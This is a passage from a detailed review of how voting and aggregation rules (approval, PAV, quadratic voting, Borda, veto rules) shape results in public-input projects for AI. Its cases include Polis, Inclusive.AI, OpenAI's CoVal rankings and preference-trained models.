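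In one test, researchers combined votes from two Reddit forums, r/politics and r/Conservative, and selected ten comments. Under approval voting, about 60% of voters approved seven or more of the ten, but about 25% approved at most one. A version of PAV reduced that poorly represented share to less than 10%, but the share who approved seven or more fell to about 40%.

In *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2026) used 18 Polis datasets to study coverage, the share of people who agree with at least one statement on the list. They compared approval and a version of PAV with two methods designed to maximise coverage. On lists of eight statements, the better of the two coverage methods covered on average 6.3% more people than approval and 8.6% more than PAV. The coverage methods reached about 80% of participants, so the gap with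 approval was roughly five people in every hundred.

PAV had lower coverage than approval on at least three of the datasets. This does not make PAV less proportional, because coverage counts a person as fully satisfied once the selection includes one statement they approve of. In the 51–49 example, nine statements from one bloc and one from the other would achieve perfect coverage.

These measures don't show whether participants notice a difference. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which Venkat (2024) showed a nationally representative sample summaries from Polis and from other algorithms. People felt better represented by the summary based on social choice theory than by the Polis one.

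### How to count votes that nobody cast

People in the 18 Polis datasets saw only 18.2% of the statements on average. In the Taiwanese government's consultation on Uber, they saw about 5%. Researchers have to decide how to interpret the missing votes before applying any of the rules above, and that decision can change which statements are chosen.

Suppose 200 people see statement X and 120 agree, while 100 people see statement Y and 90 agree. If a rule counts only the votes cast, as Polis's own approval ranking does, Y leads 90% to 60%. If it counts every missing vote as disapproval, X leads 120 approvals to 90 because more people saw it.

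Lindeboom and colleagues counted missing and neutral votes as disapproval. They doubted that the votes people had cast were a good guide to the missing ones, because Polis does not choose statements evenly and, in many consultations, up to a third of participants voted only once. Their method gives the minimum coverage for each list, but the gap between two rules could be larger or smaller with complete votes.

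They also point out that because 56% of the votes cast were approvals, extrapolating from them would make high coverage trivial. As a rough calculation, if each person agreed with a random 56% of statements, a random list of eight would leave out about one person in 750. After Lindeboom and colleagues filled in the missing votes and removed the most popular statements, only about 9% of the entries were approvals. At that rate, a random list of eight would leave out 47% of people. The choice of rule can therefore look important or almost irrelevant in the same consultation, depending on how researchers treat the missing votes.

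Other researchers predict the missing votes. The experiments in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* predicted them from patterns in the existing votes. According to Revel and Pénigaud, Remesh also uses a language model, with a reported accuracy of 75% to 80%. Hafid and colleagues rounded Remesh's predictions to yes or no, so some of the approvals in their main comparison are probably wrong. The British check is therefore more valuable than its tiny groups might suggest, because its votes are complete.

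A platform can also reduce the problem by choosing which statements to show. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* proposes an algorithm that shows each new participant the statements that look most promising so far. In simulations with 20 votes per person, it passed the proportionality test in 83% of cases, while approval passed in only 62%, even with every vote available. For coverage, Lindeboom and colleagues' methods achieved 85% to 95% of their complete-vote score when each simulated participant saw about 20 statements.

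### How Polis shapes the votes

Gelauff examined 119 Polis conversations, each with a hundred or more participants, and traced how the software and the organisers had influenced the votes. Polis decides which statement a person sees next by a weighted random draw. Gelauff derived the weight from the source code:

weight = [(1 − *p*) × (*E* + 1) × *a* × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

Here *a* and *p* are the shares of voters who agreed and passed, with a small correction like the one in GAC. *E* measures how strongly the statement separates people on the opinion map, and *S* is the number of votes it has so far. The last term gives new statements a chance to be seen.

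The formula has no matching term for disagreement, so it favours statements that people agree with. If two otherwise similar statements have ten votes each, one that everyone agreed with has 121 times the weight of one that everyone disagreed with. With 30 votes each, the ratio is 961. This matters most when researchers count missing votes as disapproval, because a statement that Polis shows more often can collect more approvals. Scoring only the votes cast avoids that advantage, but the less popular statements still have fewer votes, so their scores are less reliable.

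Polis weighted all statements equally until January 2018, and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. The same consultation could therefore have drawn different votes from the same public in late 2025 than in 2024.

Organisers influence the list too. The median organiser wrote 23 statements before voting began. Organisers' statements drew more disagreement than participants' statements did (29% of votes, compared with 17%). In the 112 conversations that Gelauff could classify by type, organisers rejected about 45% of the statements that participants submitted.

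Polis's bridging score depends on the number of opinion groups, which also depends partly on how the software calculates them. Polis updates its groups continuously during a conversation, and each update starts from the previous one. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from scratch using the final votes, the number matched Polis's in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more accurate.

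### When a language model writes the statements

Choosing only from statements that participants wrote limits the list to their wording. A language model can instead draft new statements for an aggregation rule to choose from. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) tried this at DeepMind with small groups of people in the UK, and reported the work in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Each person wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. One model drafted 16 consensus statements, and a second predicted how much each person would agree with each draft.

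To combine the predictions, Bakker and colleagues used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

*W* = [(1/*n*) × the sum of *u*^(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − α))

where *u* is each person's predicted agreement and α sets how much weight the least satisfied people have. At α = 0 the formula is the ordinary average. As α approaches 1 it ranks drafts by the product of everyone's scores, and as α grows without limit it considers only the lowest score. The last two resemble GAC and the bridging rule in the Remesh study, but with individuals in place of groups.

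Suppose four people would rate one draft 7, 7, 7 and 1, and another 5, 5, 5 and 5. The average favours the first draft, while the product and the minimum favour the second. Yet Bakker and colleagues compared statements chosen under different formulas and found no reliable difference in average agreement or in the least satisfied member's agreement. Their explanation is that the statements chosen by average already reflected minority views.

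This null result concerns only how people rated the chosen statements, so the formulas may still have picked different drafts. Fine-tuning the drafting model clearly increased agreement compared with simply prompting it, but choosing the best of 16 drafts instead of using a single one added less than a third as much (coefficients of 0.40 and 0.12 in the statistical model). The choice of formula would probably make even less difference. Whose opinions the drafting model received mattered more. People whose opinions the researchers had secretly left out rated the statements about half a point lower on a seven-point scale.

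Generative Social Choice, a project with an OpenAI grant, produces a list of statements instead of a single consensus statement. As Revel and Pénigaud explain, to fill five places on the list for 100 people, a language model first writes a statement meant to satisfy 20 of them. The system predicts how everyone would rate it, sets aside the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, and repeats the process with the rest. The method is mathematically guaranteed to satisfy a form of justified representation, but its practical value depends on how accurately the model predicts people's ratings.

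The project built one proportional rule into its process, so its results don't show what another rule would have produced. Participants also rated statements that a language model had written without the procedure, and liked them about as much as those the procedure produced. But average ratings are a poor test of a proportional rule, because such a rule might improve the list for a minority without changing the average.

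The Habermas Machine (2024) also drafts statements and then selects among them, but it uses rankings instead of welfare formulas. It predicts how each person would rank the drafts and combines the rankings by the Schulze method, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. The developers chose this method partly because it handles near-identical options well, and language models often produce them. Under plurality, three versions of a popular draft could split its supporters and let a less popular one win. Participants then rank the top four drafts themselves, so the final choice depends on real votes instead of predictions.

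## Inclusive.AI, a randomised comparison of voting methods

Researchers on Inclusive.AI, a project that OpenAI funded, randomly assigned people to different voting methods and asked them all the same question about an image generator. This design could show whether people vote differently under another rule, which recounting old votes cannot show.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) launched the funding programme, offering ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratically deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 applicants competed for them. OpenAI's January update, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), summarises what the ten winning teams learned.

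The Collective Dialogues team found that in every session a small group felt strongly that it was always wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions. Majority voting overruled them. The team had looked for guidelines with support across the political spectrum, and every guideline it produced with American participants had the backing of more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Requiring such broad support protects each political camp, but it does little for a small group with members in all three, because a guideline could pass even if a quarter of each camp strongly opposed it.

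Quadratic voting is one proposed remedy, because it lets people put more of their credits on what matters most to them. Inclusive.AI tested it, and OpenAI reported that participants saw methods as fairer and more democratic if they registered strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say. People who used quadratic voting rated it about 0.4 points fairer on a five-point scale than others rated the alternative, but they gave it lower marks for participation and civil liberties. In its report to OpenAI, the team also claimed that different voting arrangements had "led to different winning outcomes".

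### Four options and two ways to count tokens

*Inclusive.AI* (Sharma, Kwon and colleagues) describes an experiment with 183 participants in two rounds. The first round had 102 people from countries in the Global South, such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, and the second had 81 people with visual impairments in the United States. A later journal article, *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026), reports 75 people in the second round and 177 in total. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, Facebook and direct messages, so the votes are a poor guide to what either population wants. Random assignment still allows a comparison between voting methods.

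Participants began with a picture that OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, had made from the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". They discussed stereotypes with a chatbot, then with one another, and finally voted on four options for the model:

1. use the current model as it is
2. use additional information about the user
3. track users' preferences and apply them
4. add specific flags or tags to requests

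The platform's voting system was modelled on those of decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online bodies whose members vote with tokens recorded on a blockchain. The experiment varied the voting method and the distribution of tokens, which made four conditions. In two, everyone had the same number of tokens. In the other two, 20% of the people held 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters.

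The grant report calls the two methods "ranked" and "quadratic" voting, but "ranked" is misleading. According to the journal article, people using that method divided their tokens among the options however they liked, which DAOs call weighted voting. Each token counts as one vote under weighted voting, while under quadratic voting the number of votes a person gives an option is the square root of the tokens they put on it.

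This difference alone can change a winner. Suppose five people have 100 tokens each.

| | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens from each of two people | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Tokens from each of three people | 36 | 0 | 64 |
| Total under weighted voting | 108 | 200 | 192 |
| Total under quadratic voting | 18 | 20 | 24 |

Option 3 wins under weighted voting, but option 4 wins under quadratic voting because the two supporters of option 3 concentrated their tokens. Under quadratic voting, 100 tokens on one option count as 10 votes, while 36 on one option and 64 on another count as 14 in total.

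Sharma and colleagues chose quadratic voting partly to help minorities influence the decisions they care about. In this example it hinders them, because the people with a single overriding concern are the minority. The usual argument for quadratic voting applies when people vote on several separate issues and can save credits on the ones that matter little to them. Inclusive.AI held one vote on one proposal, so someone who cared intensely had no more credits to spend than someone who barely cared.

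Quadratic voting reduces the power of people with many tokens. If five people hold 400 tokens each and twenty hold 25 each, the five have 80% of the votes under weighted voting. Under quadratic voting, if each person puts all their tokens on one option, each of the five casts 20 votes and each of the twenty casts five, so both groups have 100 votes.

### Did the winner change?

The table uses figures from the journal article and gives the average percentage of tokens that people put on each option. The figures for the Global South are the same as in the grant report.

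| Group | Method | Tokens | People | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South | Weighted | Equal | 27 | 14.8 | 25.5 | **32.0** | 21.0 |
| Global South | Weighted | 20/80 | 25 | 11.3 | 28.0 | **30.1** | 23.4 |
| Global South | Quadratic | Equal | 26 | 16.3 | 16.0 | **32.2** | 25.8 |
| Global South | Quadratic | 20/80 | 24 | 9.0 | 14.9 | **33.6** | 26.5 |
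| Blind US users | Weighted | Equal | 18 | 5.3 | 17.7 | 36.3 | **40.7** |
| Blind US users | Weighted | 20/80 | 18 | 10.7 | 27.8 | **38.1** | 22.3 |
| Blind US users | Quadratic | Equal | 20 | 12.1 | 21.0 | 28.2 | **33.2** |
| Blind US users | Quadratic | 20/80 | 19 | 10.8 | 21.0 | 32.1 | **34.4** |

Among people from the Global South, option 3 has the highest average in all four conditions, but second place changes from option 2 under weighted voting to option 4 under quadratic voting. Among blind users, option 4 leads in every condition except weighted voting with unequal tokens, where option 3 leads.

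These averages are not the official results. The grant report shows those results in a chart, but its text and tables don't include totals or winners. An average share weights everyone equally, whereas the official count gives more weight to people with more tokens and, under quadratic voting, to people who spread their tokens.

When everyone has equal tokens, the averages are still a good guide to which option won. Under weighted voting, the option with the highest average also has the most tokens, provided everyone uses the full budget. Quadratic voting takes square roots, which could change the order. But in each group, the shares for options 3 and 4 varied from person to person by similar amounts, so the leader would probably stay the same. On this reading, option 3 won under both methods in the Global South group, and option 4 won under both among blind users.

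The averages are much less informative when tokens are unequal. In a condition with 25 people, about five held 80% of the tokens, and under weighted voting those five could decide the result. The claim about different winning outcomes may well be true of these conditions, but the differences could reflect a few people's preferences more than any general property of the voting methods.

### What the significance tests measure

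Sharma and colleagues tested whether people divided their tokens differently across conditions, using a multivariate analysis of variance, which compares all four shares at once. In the Global South group, the voting method had a statistically significant association with the shares (p = 0.022). If the method made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one in 45 experiments. The distribution of tokens had no detectable effect (p = 0.63).

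Most of the difference came from option 2, whose average share was 11 percentage points lower under quadratic voting. That is more than three times the standard error of the gap, so it is unlikely to be noise, even allowing for it being the largest of four differences. The other options gained only about half of the share that option 2 lost. The averages in each row should add up to 100%, but in the Global South group they add up to between 84% and 93%, and the shortfall is larger under quadratic voting. Some people may have left tokens unspent, or the averages may include people who never voted. If each method's shares are scaled up to 100%, option 2 still falls from 29% to 18%.

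The effect of the voting method was no longer significant (p = 0.11) once the researchers added an interaction term, which lets this effect depend on how the tokens were distributed. They suspect that the effect would have been significant in a larger sample. The change also shouldn't be given much weight because of how the researchers coded the data. They coded the unequal distribution as 0, and in a model with an interaction this normally means that the p-value for the voting method applies only to people with unequal tokens, about half the sample. The interaction was far from significant (p = 0.93), so the simpler model is probably better.

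The finding did not replicate among the blind users. The voting method had no significant effect on their token shares (p = 0.37), and option 2's share was less than two percentage points lower under quadratic voting. With the interaction included, the distribution of tokens had a p-value of 0.08, which Sharma and colleagues call significant although it is above the usual threshold of 0.05. For the same reason as before, this effect probably applies only to weighted voting, where option 4 dropped from 41% with equal tokens to 22% with unequal ones. Each of those two figures comes from only 18 people.

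Participants discussed the issue before voting, in separate forums for each condition. The tests assume that votes are independent, but one persuasive person could have moved many votes in the same forum. This is less of a concern for the result on option 2 in the Global South group, because that option did worse in both quadratic conditions than in either weighted one, and a single lopsided discussion could not easily produce that pattern.

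### Why this is not a recount

Each condition in Inclusive.AI had different participants, about 25 per condition in the first group and fewer in the second, and different ballot instructions. Two conditions could therefore produce different winners for reasons other than the counting rule.

Chance can have a large effect in groups this small. Individual shares had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, so the average for 25 people has a standard error of about four points. In the Global South group, option 3 led option 2 by only two points under weighted voting with unequal tokens. Another 25 people from the same pool could easily have reversed that order under the same method.

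The researchers could fairly easily separate the effect of the counting rule from the other causes, because every ballot recorded how a person divided their tokens. They could take the ballots cast under weighted voting with equal tokens, replace each entry with its square root, add up the results and see whether the winner changed. Sharma and colleagues have posted research data online but do not report such a recount.

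Recounting ballots under a different rule assumes that people would have cast the same ballots under that rule. The experiment tests this assumption, which apparently failed in the Global South group. Option 2 received 27% of the tokens on average under weighted voting and 15% under quadratic voting, before square roots were taken. Recounting the weighted ballots with the quadratic formula would therefore have overstated its support. The experiment does not explain why people gave option 2 a smaller share of their tokens under quadratic voting. The effect did not appear among blind users, which suggests that it depends on the group or was partly chance.

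### A second experiment, on a presidential debate

Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) repeated the design with a different question in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, published at the AI conference AIES in 2025. They recruited 114 American adults, more evenly balanced between women and men than in the first study. Participants saw GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, talked to a chatbot and to each other as before, then voted under one of four conditions. The options were to keep the current model, provide more specific facts, add a user feedback loop, or analyse the speakers' emotions and sentiment.

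| Method | Tokens | People | Keep model | More facts | Feedback loop | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | Equal | 27 | 11.9 | **39.4** | 19.0 | 29.3 |
| Weighted | 20/80 | 28 | 14.0 | **40.4** | 18.8 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic | Equal | 29 | 8.1 | **43.0** | 15.2 | 26.0 |
| Quadratic | 20/80 | 30 | 11.9 | **32.7** | 21.9 | 30.8 |

The options rank in the same order by average in all four conditions, with "more facts" first and "emotions" second. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless write in the abstract that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes". The significant coefficients they report for voting method are for participants' ratings of the process, and when they discuss the token shares, they describe people's preferences as stable.

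Inclusive.AI suggests that early adopters influenced the outcome where tokens were unequal, because the gap between the feedback loop and emotions was narrower there. The averages cannot show this because they count each person once, however many tokens that person held. The narrower gap means that people in those conditions divided their tokens a little differently, which could easily happen by chance. The official totals might also differ from the averages, most plausibly under quadratic voting with unequal tokens, where the top two options are only two points apart.

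The two studies compare weighted and quadratic voting with equal tokens three times, once in the Global South group, once among blind users and once about the debate. Each time, the same option has the highest average under both methods. Three small comparisons cannot establish how often the methods disagree, but they do not support the idea that switching between them regularly changes the winner.

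### Quadratic voting in theory and in use

Voters have the most influence under weighted voting if they put every token on one option, but under quadratic voting they do better to divide their tokens. For example, if a voter values a vote for option 4 twice as much as a vote for option 3, the best way to divide 100 tokens is to put 80 on option 4 and 20 on option 3, which gives them about 8.9 and 4.5 votes.

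Participants did not clearly follow these incentives. With equal tokens, blind users spread their tokens more evenly on average under quadratic voting, as the theory predicts, but in the debate study the most popular option received a larger share under quadratic than under weighted voting. Average shares can hide what individuals did. Many people were also probably using a quadratic ballot for the first time, as one participant in the first study said they were.

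Lalley and Weyl made the best-known theoretical case for quadratic voting. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), they proved that the quadratic price is the only one that leads to efficient decisions whatever people's preferences, provided voters take the price of influence as given. The argument depends on voters giving up something of value when they vote. Inclusive.AI's tokens had no use beyond the vote, so the way people spent them showed which options they preferred and by how much, but not how much the whole question mattered to one person compared with another.

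Other theorists have found settings where quadratic voting can do worse than ordinary linear voting. Benhaim and colleagues studied decisions where everyone wants the best proposal but some voters know more about the proposals' quality. The rising price of votes can push these better-informed voters towards abstaining, and linear voting can produce better decisions. Tamai and Kasahara found that quadratic voting limits the power of large token holders but is more vulnerable than linear voting to collusion through bribes. Both results could matter for AI policy, where expertise is uneven and companies have money at stake.

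Fake accounts are a more immediate problem. Under quadratic voting, one person with 100 tokens can buy ten votes for an option, but by splitting the tokens equally among four accounts they can buy twenty. Under weighted voting, splitting tokens leaves the person's total voting power unchanged. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) warns that a related system, in which voting power is the square root of the tokens a member owns, has the same weakness and needs reliable identity checks. Inclusive.AI let people sign up with an email address, which was adequate for an experiment with recruited participants. For public use, Sharma and colleagues suggest biometric or identity-document checks.

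Quadratic voting has been tested with a wider public at least once, in an online poll in Harlem in spring 2023. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* describes how the organisation worked with a city council member to ask residents about proposals for public spending. As far as the organisation knows, no American public official had previously used online quadratic voting that was open to a whole constituency. The method suits a budget with many proposals better than it suited Inclusive.AI's single question, because residents who put most of their credits on one project have to give up influence over the others.

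## Public rankings of chatbot answers collected by OpenAI

In 2025 OpenAI asked roughly a thousand people to rank chatbot answers to contested questions. It then published each person's rankings, so other researchers can apply different aggregation rules to the same data.

The consultation concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the participants lived in 19 countries, about a third in the United States, and all could read English. They judged answers to prompts rather than commenting on the document itself. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer may depend on a person's values. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking and rated criteria that an answer might meet. OpenAI generated three of the answers to represent different realistic opinions,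 and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o.

### From the rankings to the Model Spec

OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The company tried two ways of turning these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes, tested them, and kept those that brought its own rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, taking into account safety policy and changes already under way.

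OpenAI did not use a voting rule to turn the ballots into the final text, and it did not ask participants whether they supported the final proposals. A recount can therefore show which answers participants favoured under each rule, but not whether another rule would have changed the Model Spec.

### Fourteen ballots about beef

In one of the published conversations, a user asks whether people should stop eating beef. Answer A lists considerations on several sides, B stresses personal freedom, C defends beef as part of many cultures, and D says people should definitely stop. Fourteen participants ranked the four answers and could flag any as unacceptable.

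| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda points | 32.5 | 31.5 | 16 | 4 |
| People who flagged it | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The top row omits one person, who ranked A and B joint first. In the Borda count, a tie gives each answer half a point. A wins under the usual rules of plurality, instant runoff and the Borda count, and is also the Condorcet winner, although it beats B by only 7 votes to 6. But rules for deciding which answers are acceptable give different results on the same ballots, as explained below.

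### How CoVal combines ranks and ratings

In January 2026, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released the criteria that participants had rated and written, along with a method for scoring answers against them. Participants had rated six prepared criteria for each prompt on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own, which other participants did not see. After the researchers removed unclear and irrelevant material, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

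To check their scores, Hitzig and colleagues needed a single crowd ranking of the answers to each prompt, so they averaged each answer's position across people's rankings. When everyone ranks every answer, this gives the same order as the Borda count, because moving up one position always adds one Borda point. In the beef example, A has an average position of 1.68 and B has 1.75.

The criteria come in two versions, each with its own scoring rule. CoVal-full keeps every usable criterion, even if some conflict. An answer earns points for each criterion it meets:

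points = mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The score is the sum of these points divided by the highest achievable total. Each criterion's weight is the fourth root of its number of raters, so the weight rises slowly as the number of raters grows. One rater gives a weight of 1, 16 raters give 2, and 81 raters give 3.

Suppose answer P meets a criterion that 16 people gave an average rating of 6, while answer Q meets a criterion that one person wrote and rated 10.

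| Weight | Answer P | Answer Q | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (mean rating only) | 6 | 10 | Q |
| Fourth root of the number of raters | 12 | 10 | P |
| Number of raters (sum of all ratings) | 96 | 10 | P |

If Q met a second criterion of the same kind, it would score 20 and overtake P under the fourth-root rule, so two people would outweigh sixteen. P would still be far ahead under the last rule.

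Criteria with a single rater probably have a large influence on CoVal-full. The average prompt has 15.4 criteria and 16.7 participants. If everyone rated the same six criteria, the other nine or so each came from one person. If all ratings were equally strong, the single-rater criteria would have about 44% of the total weight, compared with 9% if weight were proportional to the number of raters. Their actual share could be higher, because when raters disagree, their average rating moves towards zero.

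CoVal-core is much shorter. Hitzig and colleagues used language models and human review to reword the criteria so that all of them were positive, merge those that made the same point, and keep up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. About 95% of prompts have four. An answer's score is the share of these criteria that it meets, so how strongly people rated a criterion affects whether it is included but not how much it counts.

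Leaving out conflicting criteria can remove a dispute from the record. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one criterion in CoVal-full, the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user requests it. Under another, it should include relevant Islamic context. Neither criterion is in CoVal-core. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

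The researchers tested CoVal-full and CoVal-core on new answers to 140 prompts, with 982 people ranking three answers per prompt. CoVal-full put 75% of pairs of answers in the same order as the crowd, and CoVal-core 76%. The two versions agreed with each other on about 90% of pairs, so they differed on roughly 42 of the 420 pairs (three per prompt). Depending on how those pairs were spread across prompts, the versions ranked the answers differently on somewhere between 10% and 30% of prompts.

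The two versions also contain different criteria, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the aggregation rule. The answers were closely related, since two of the three were rewrites of the one ranked highest in the original study. Agreement could be higher or lower for answers that take opposing positions. But on both sets of criteria, the "thinking" versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 scored higher than the chat versions, which is one of the study's main findings about OpenAI's own models.

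Hitzig and colleagues caution that different aggregation choices produce different scores and that there is "no single 'correct' way to aggregate preferences". They released the raw ratings partly so that others could try better methods.

### Deciding which answers are acceptable

A developer may want to know which answers a chatbot is allowed to give, rather than which one is best. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) applied several rules for deciding this to 319 CoVal prompts. They counted participants as approving every answer they had not flagged as unacceptable. Each rule can accept any number of the four answers to each prompt, including none.

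The simplest aggregation rule is a majority threshold, which accepts an answer if at least half of the participants approve it. This can leave a minority with an answer it strongly opposes.

A minority veto addresses that problem by letting a large enough group block an answer that all its members rank near the bottom. Larger groups can block answers that are ranked higher. A group with a share *s* of the participants can block an answer if all its members prefer more than 1 − *s* of the available answers to it. With four answers, a group whose members all rank the same answer last prefers the other three, or three quarters of the answers, so it needs more than a quarter of the participants to block the last one. If its members agree on only two better answers, it needs more than half.

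In a group of 16 participants, five who flag D and rank it last can block it even though the other 11 approve. The veto can also be weaker than the majority threshold. Suppose nine people flag C, but three prefer A and B to it, another three prefer A and D, and the last three prefer B and D. They do not agree on enough better answers to block C, so it passes with seven approvals.

The third reason to exclude an answer is that a clearly better one exists. Dong and colleagues argue that if everyone approves an answer, it is hard to justify accepting another that somebody finds unacceptable.

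The researchers also tested these rules on other data. In a survey about kidney allocation, 301 people had stated how much weight they gave to eight characteristics of patients. From these weights, the researchers calculated which patients each person would approve, out of 100 randomly generated at a time. They also used data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. The voters were 137 models, each fitted to the choices of people in one country, and the options were 100 random policies.

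| Data | Cases | Majority threshold accepted an option that a minority could block | Veto rule accepted an option that most did not approve | Cases with a unanimously approved option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 | 175 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 37 | 60 | 0 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Election surveys | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Computer-generated votes | 600 | 115 | 347 | 0 |

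In each of the 50 CoVal cases in the third column, the majority threshold accepted an answer that the veto rule would block. The reverse happened in the 52 cases in the next column. Some prompts may be in both groups, so the two rules disagreed on between 52 and 102 of the 319 prompts, or 16% to 32%.

The 60 out of 60 results for kidney allocation and the Moral Machine are less informative than they look. Every kidney case used the same voters and changed only the random patients, and the Moral Machine cases reused the same 137 countries. In the computer-generated elections, the veto rule accepted unpopular options more often as the number of options rose from 5 to 50, so part of the difference from CoVal may come from having 100 options instead of four. In the election surveys, many voters ranked only their favourites, so there was little information about the candidates they most disliked.

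Dong and colleagues propose a compromise between the threshold and the veto. Their rule compares the size of the objecting group with the number of people who approve the option, rather than with the whole electorate, so a less popular option is easier to block. The rule had no failures of either kind on any dataset, which was certain in advance because the researchers had proved that it never accepts an option that lacks majority approval or that the ordinary veto would block.

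Even when everyone approves of the same answer, the compromise can still accept answers that some people do not approve of. It did this on 132 of the 175 CoVal prompts that had a unanimously approved answer. The majority threshold did this on 150, the veto rule on 154, and a rule that compared people's average satisfaction with their average standard for approval on 132. In all 60 Moral Machine cases, there was a policy that every country approved of, but all four rules accepted policies that some countries did not.

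### One person's veto

Dong and colleagues compare answers head-to-head in a way that prioritizes those everyone approves. For any two answers, they count the people who approve the first but not the second, plus those who approve neither but prefer the first. People who approve both don't affect the comparison. They accept the smallest set of answers that beats everything outside it.

Because of this last feature, one of the 14 ballots about beef decides between A and B. Thirteen people approve both answers, so only the remaining person's ranking counts when the rule compares them. That person flagged all four answers, commenting "we all deserve good things", and ranked B first. B therefore beats A by one vote to none and is the only answer the rule accepts. Without this ballot, A and B would both have unanimous approval, and the rule would accept both. The majority threshold and the veto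 rule each accept A, B and C with or without this ballot.

With about 15 participants per prompt, one careless or unusual person can determine whether an answer has unanimous approval. A larger panel would not solve this, because it is more likely to include such a person. A developer could instead require, for instance, 95% approval, but would then have to justify that number.

Dong and colleagues' choice of prompts also affects the results, because they dropped those on which nobody had flagged an answer. The threshold and veto rules would both accept all four answers on such prompts, so leaving them out raises the measured rate of disagreement. CoVal has 986 prompts after cleaning. If the 667 not in the study all lacked a flagged answer, the two rules would disagree on only 5% to 10% of the full set.

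Participants ranked the answers but did not say how much better one was than another, so the researchers treated each step in the rankings as equal. This assumption matters most for the rule based on average satisfaction. It matters much less for the threshold, which needs only approvals, and for the veto, which needs approvals and the order of the answers.

### Does the choice of rule affect the trained model?

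Different collective results may not lead to different chatbots, because training could blur the distinctions. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, using five-point scales. About three people rated each of the 1,761 different answers, and they disagreed roughly 85% of the time.

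In one experiment, the researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained models on each result. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preferences between answers without a separate reward model. They repeated the experiment on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They then used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the trained models' answers, and its judgements agreed with human experts' 85% of the time.

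| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity compared with no training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as keeping only unanimous ratings. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is informative.

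The aggregation rules almost certainly also differed in how much training data they left. Keeping every rating leaves 5,475 ratings, while averaging them or using only the first rater's leaves one per answer. Requiring unanimity discards most of the answers, leaving perhaps 260. The poor result for unanimity may therefore have little to do with how it treats minorities.

Averaging and majority voting are easier to compare, since both produce at most one rating per answer. Averaging reduced toxicity by about 45% more than majority voting did. The two methods may still have used different amounts of data, because three people using a five-point scale often have no majority. Averaging also did nearly as well as keeping every rating, although it doesn't record how far the raters disagreed. This suggests that much of the benefit came from letting every rating influence the result, and less from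 preserving the disagreement.

The experiment is good evidence that the way developers combine ratings can change a model's behaviour. It does not show which method represents the raters best, because the researchers measured how toxic the answers were, not whether the raters were satisfied with them.

### Why preference training resembles a Borda count

A reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons ranks answers in Borda order, provided it can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues include a short proof.

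For a single prompt, let P(*y* over *z*) be the share of annotators who prefer answer *y* to answer *z*, and let *r*(*y*) be the score that the reward model gives to *y*. The model predicts this share as σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, and a larger gap gives a prediction closer to 0% or 100%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise

loss = −average over all pairs of [P(*y* over *z*) × log σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))]

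At the minimum, a tiny change in any one score must leave the loss unchanged. Working out this condition for an answer *y* gives

average over *z* of P(*y* over *z*) = average over *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))

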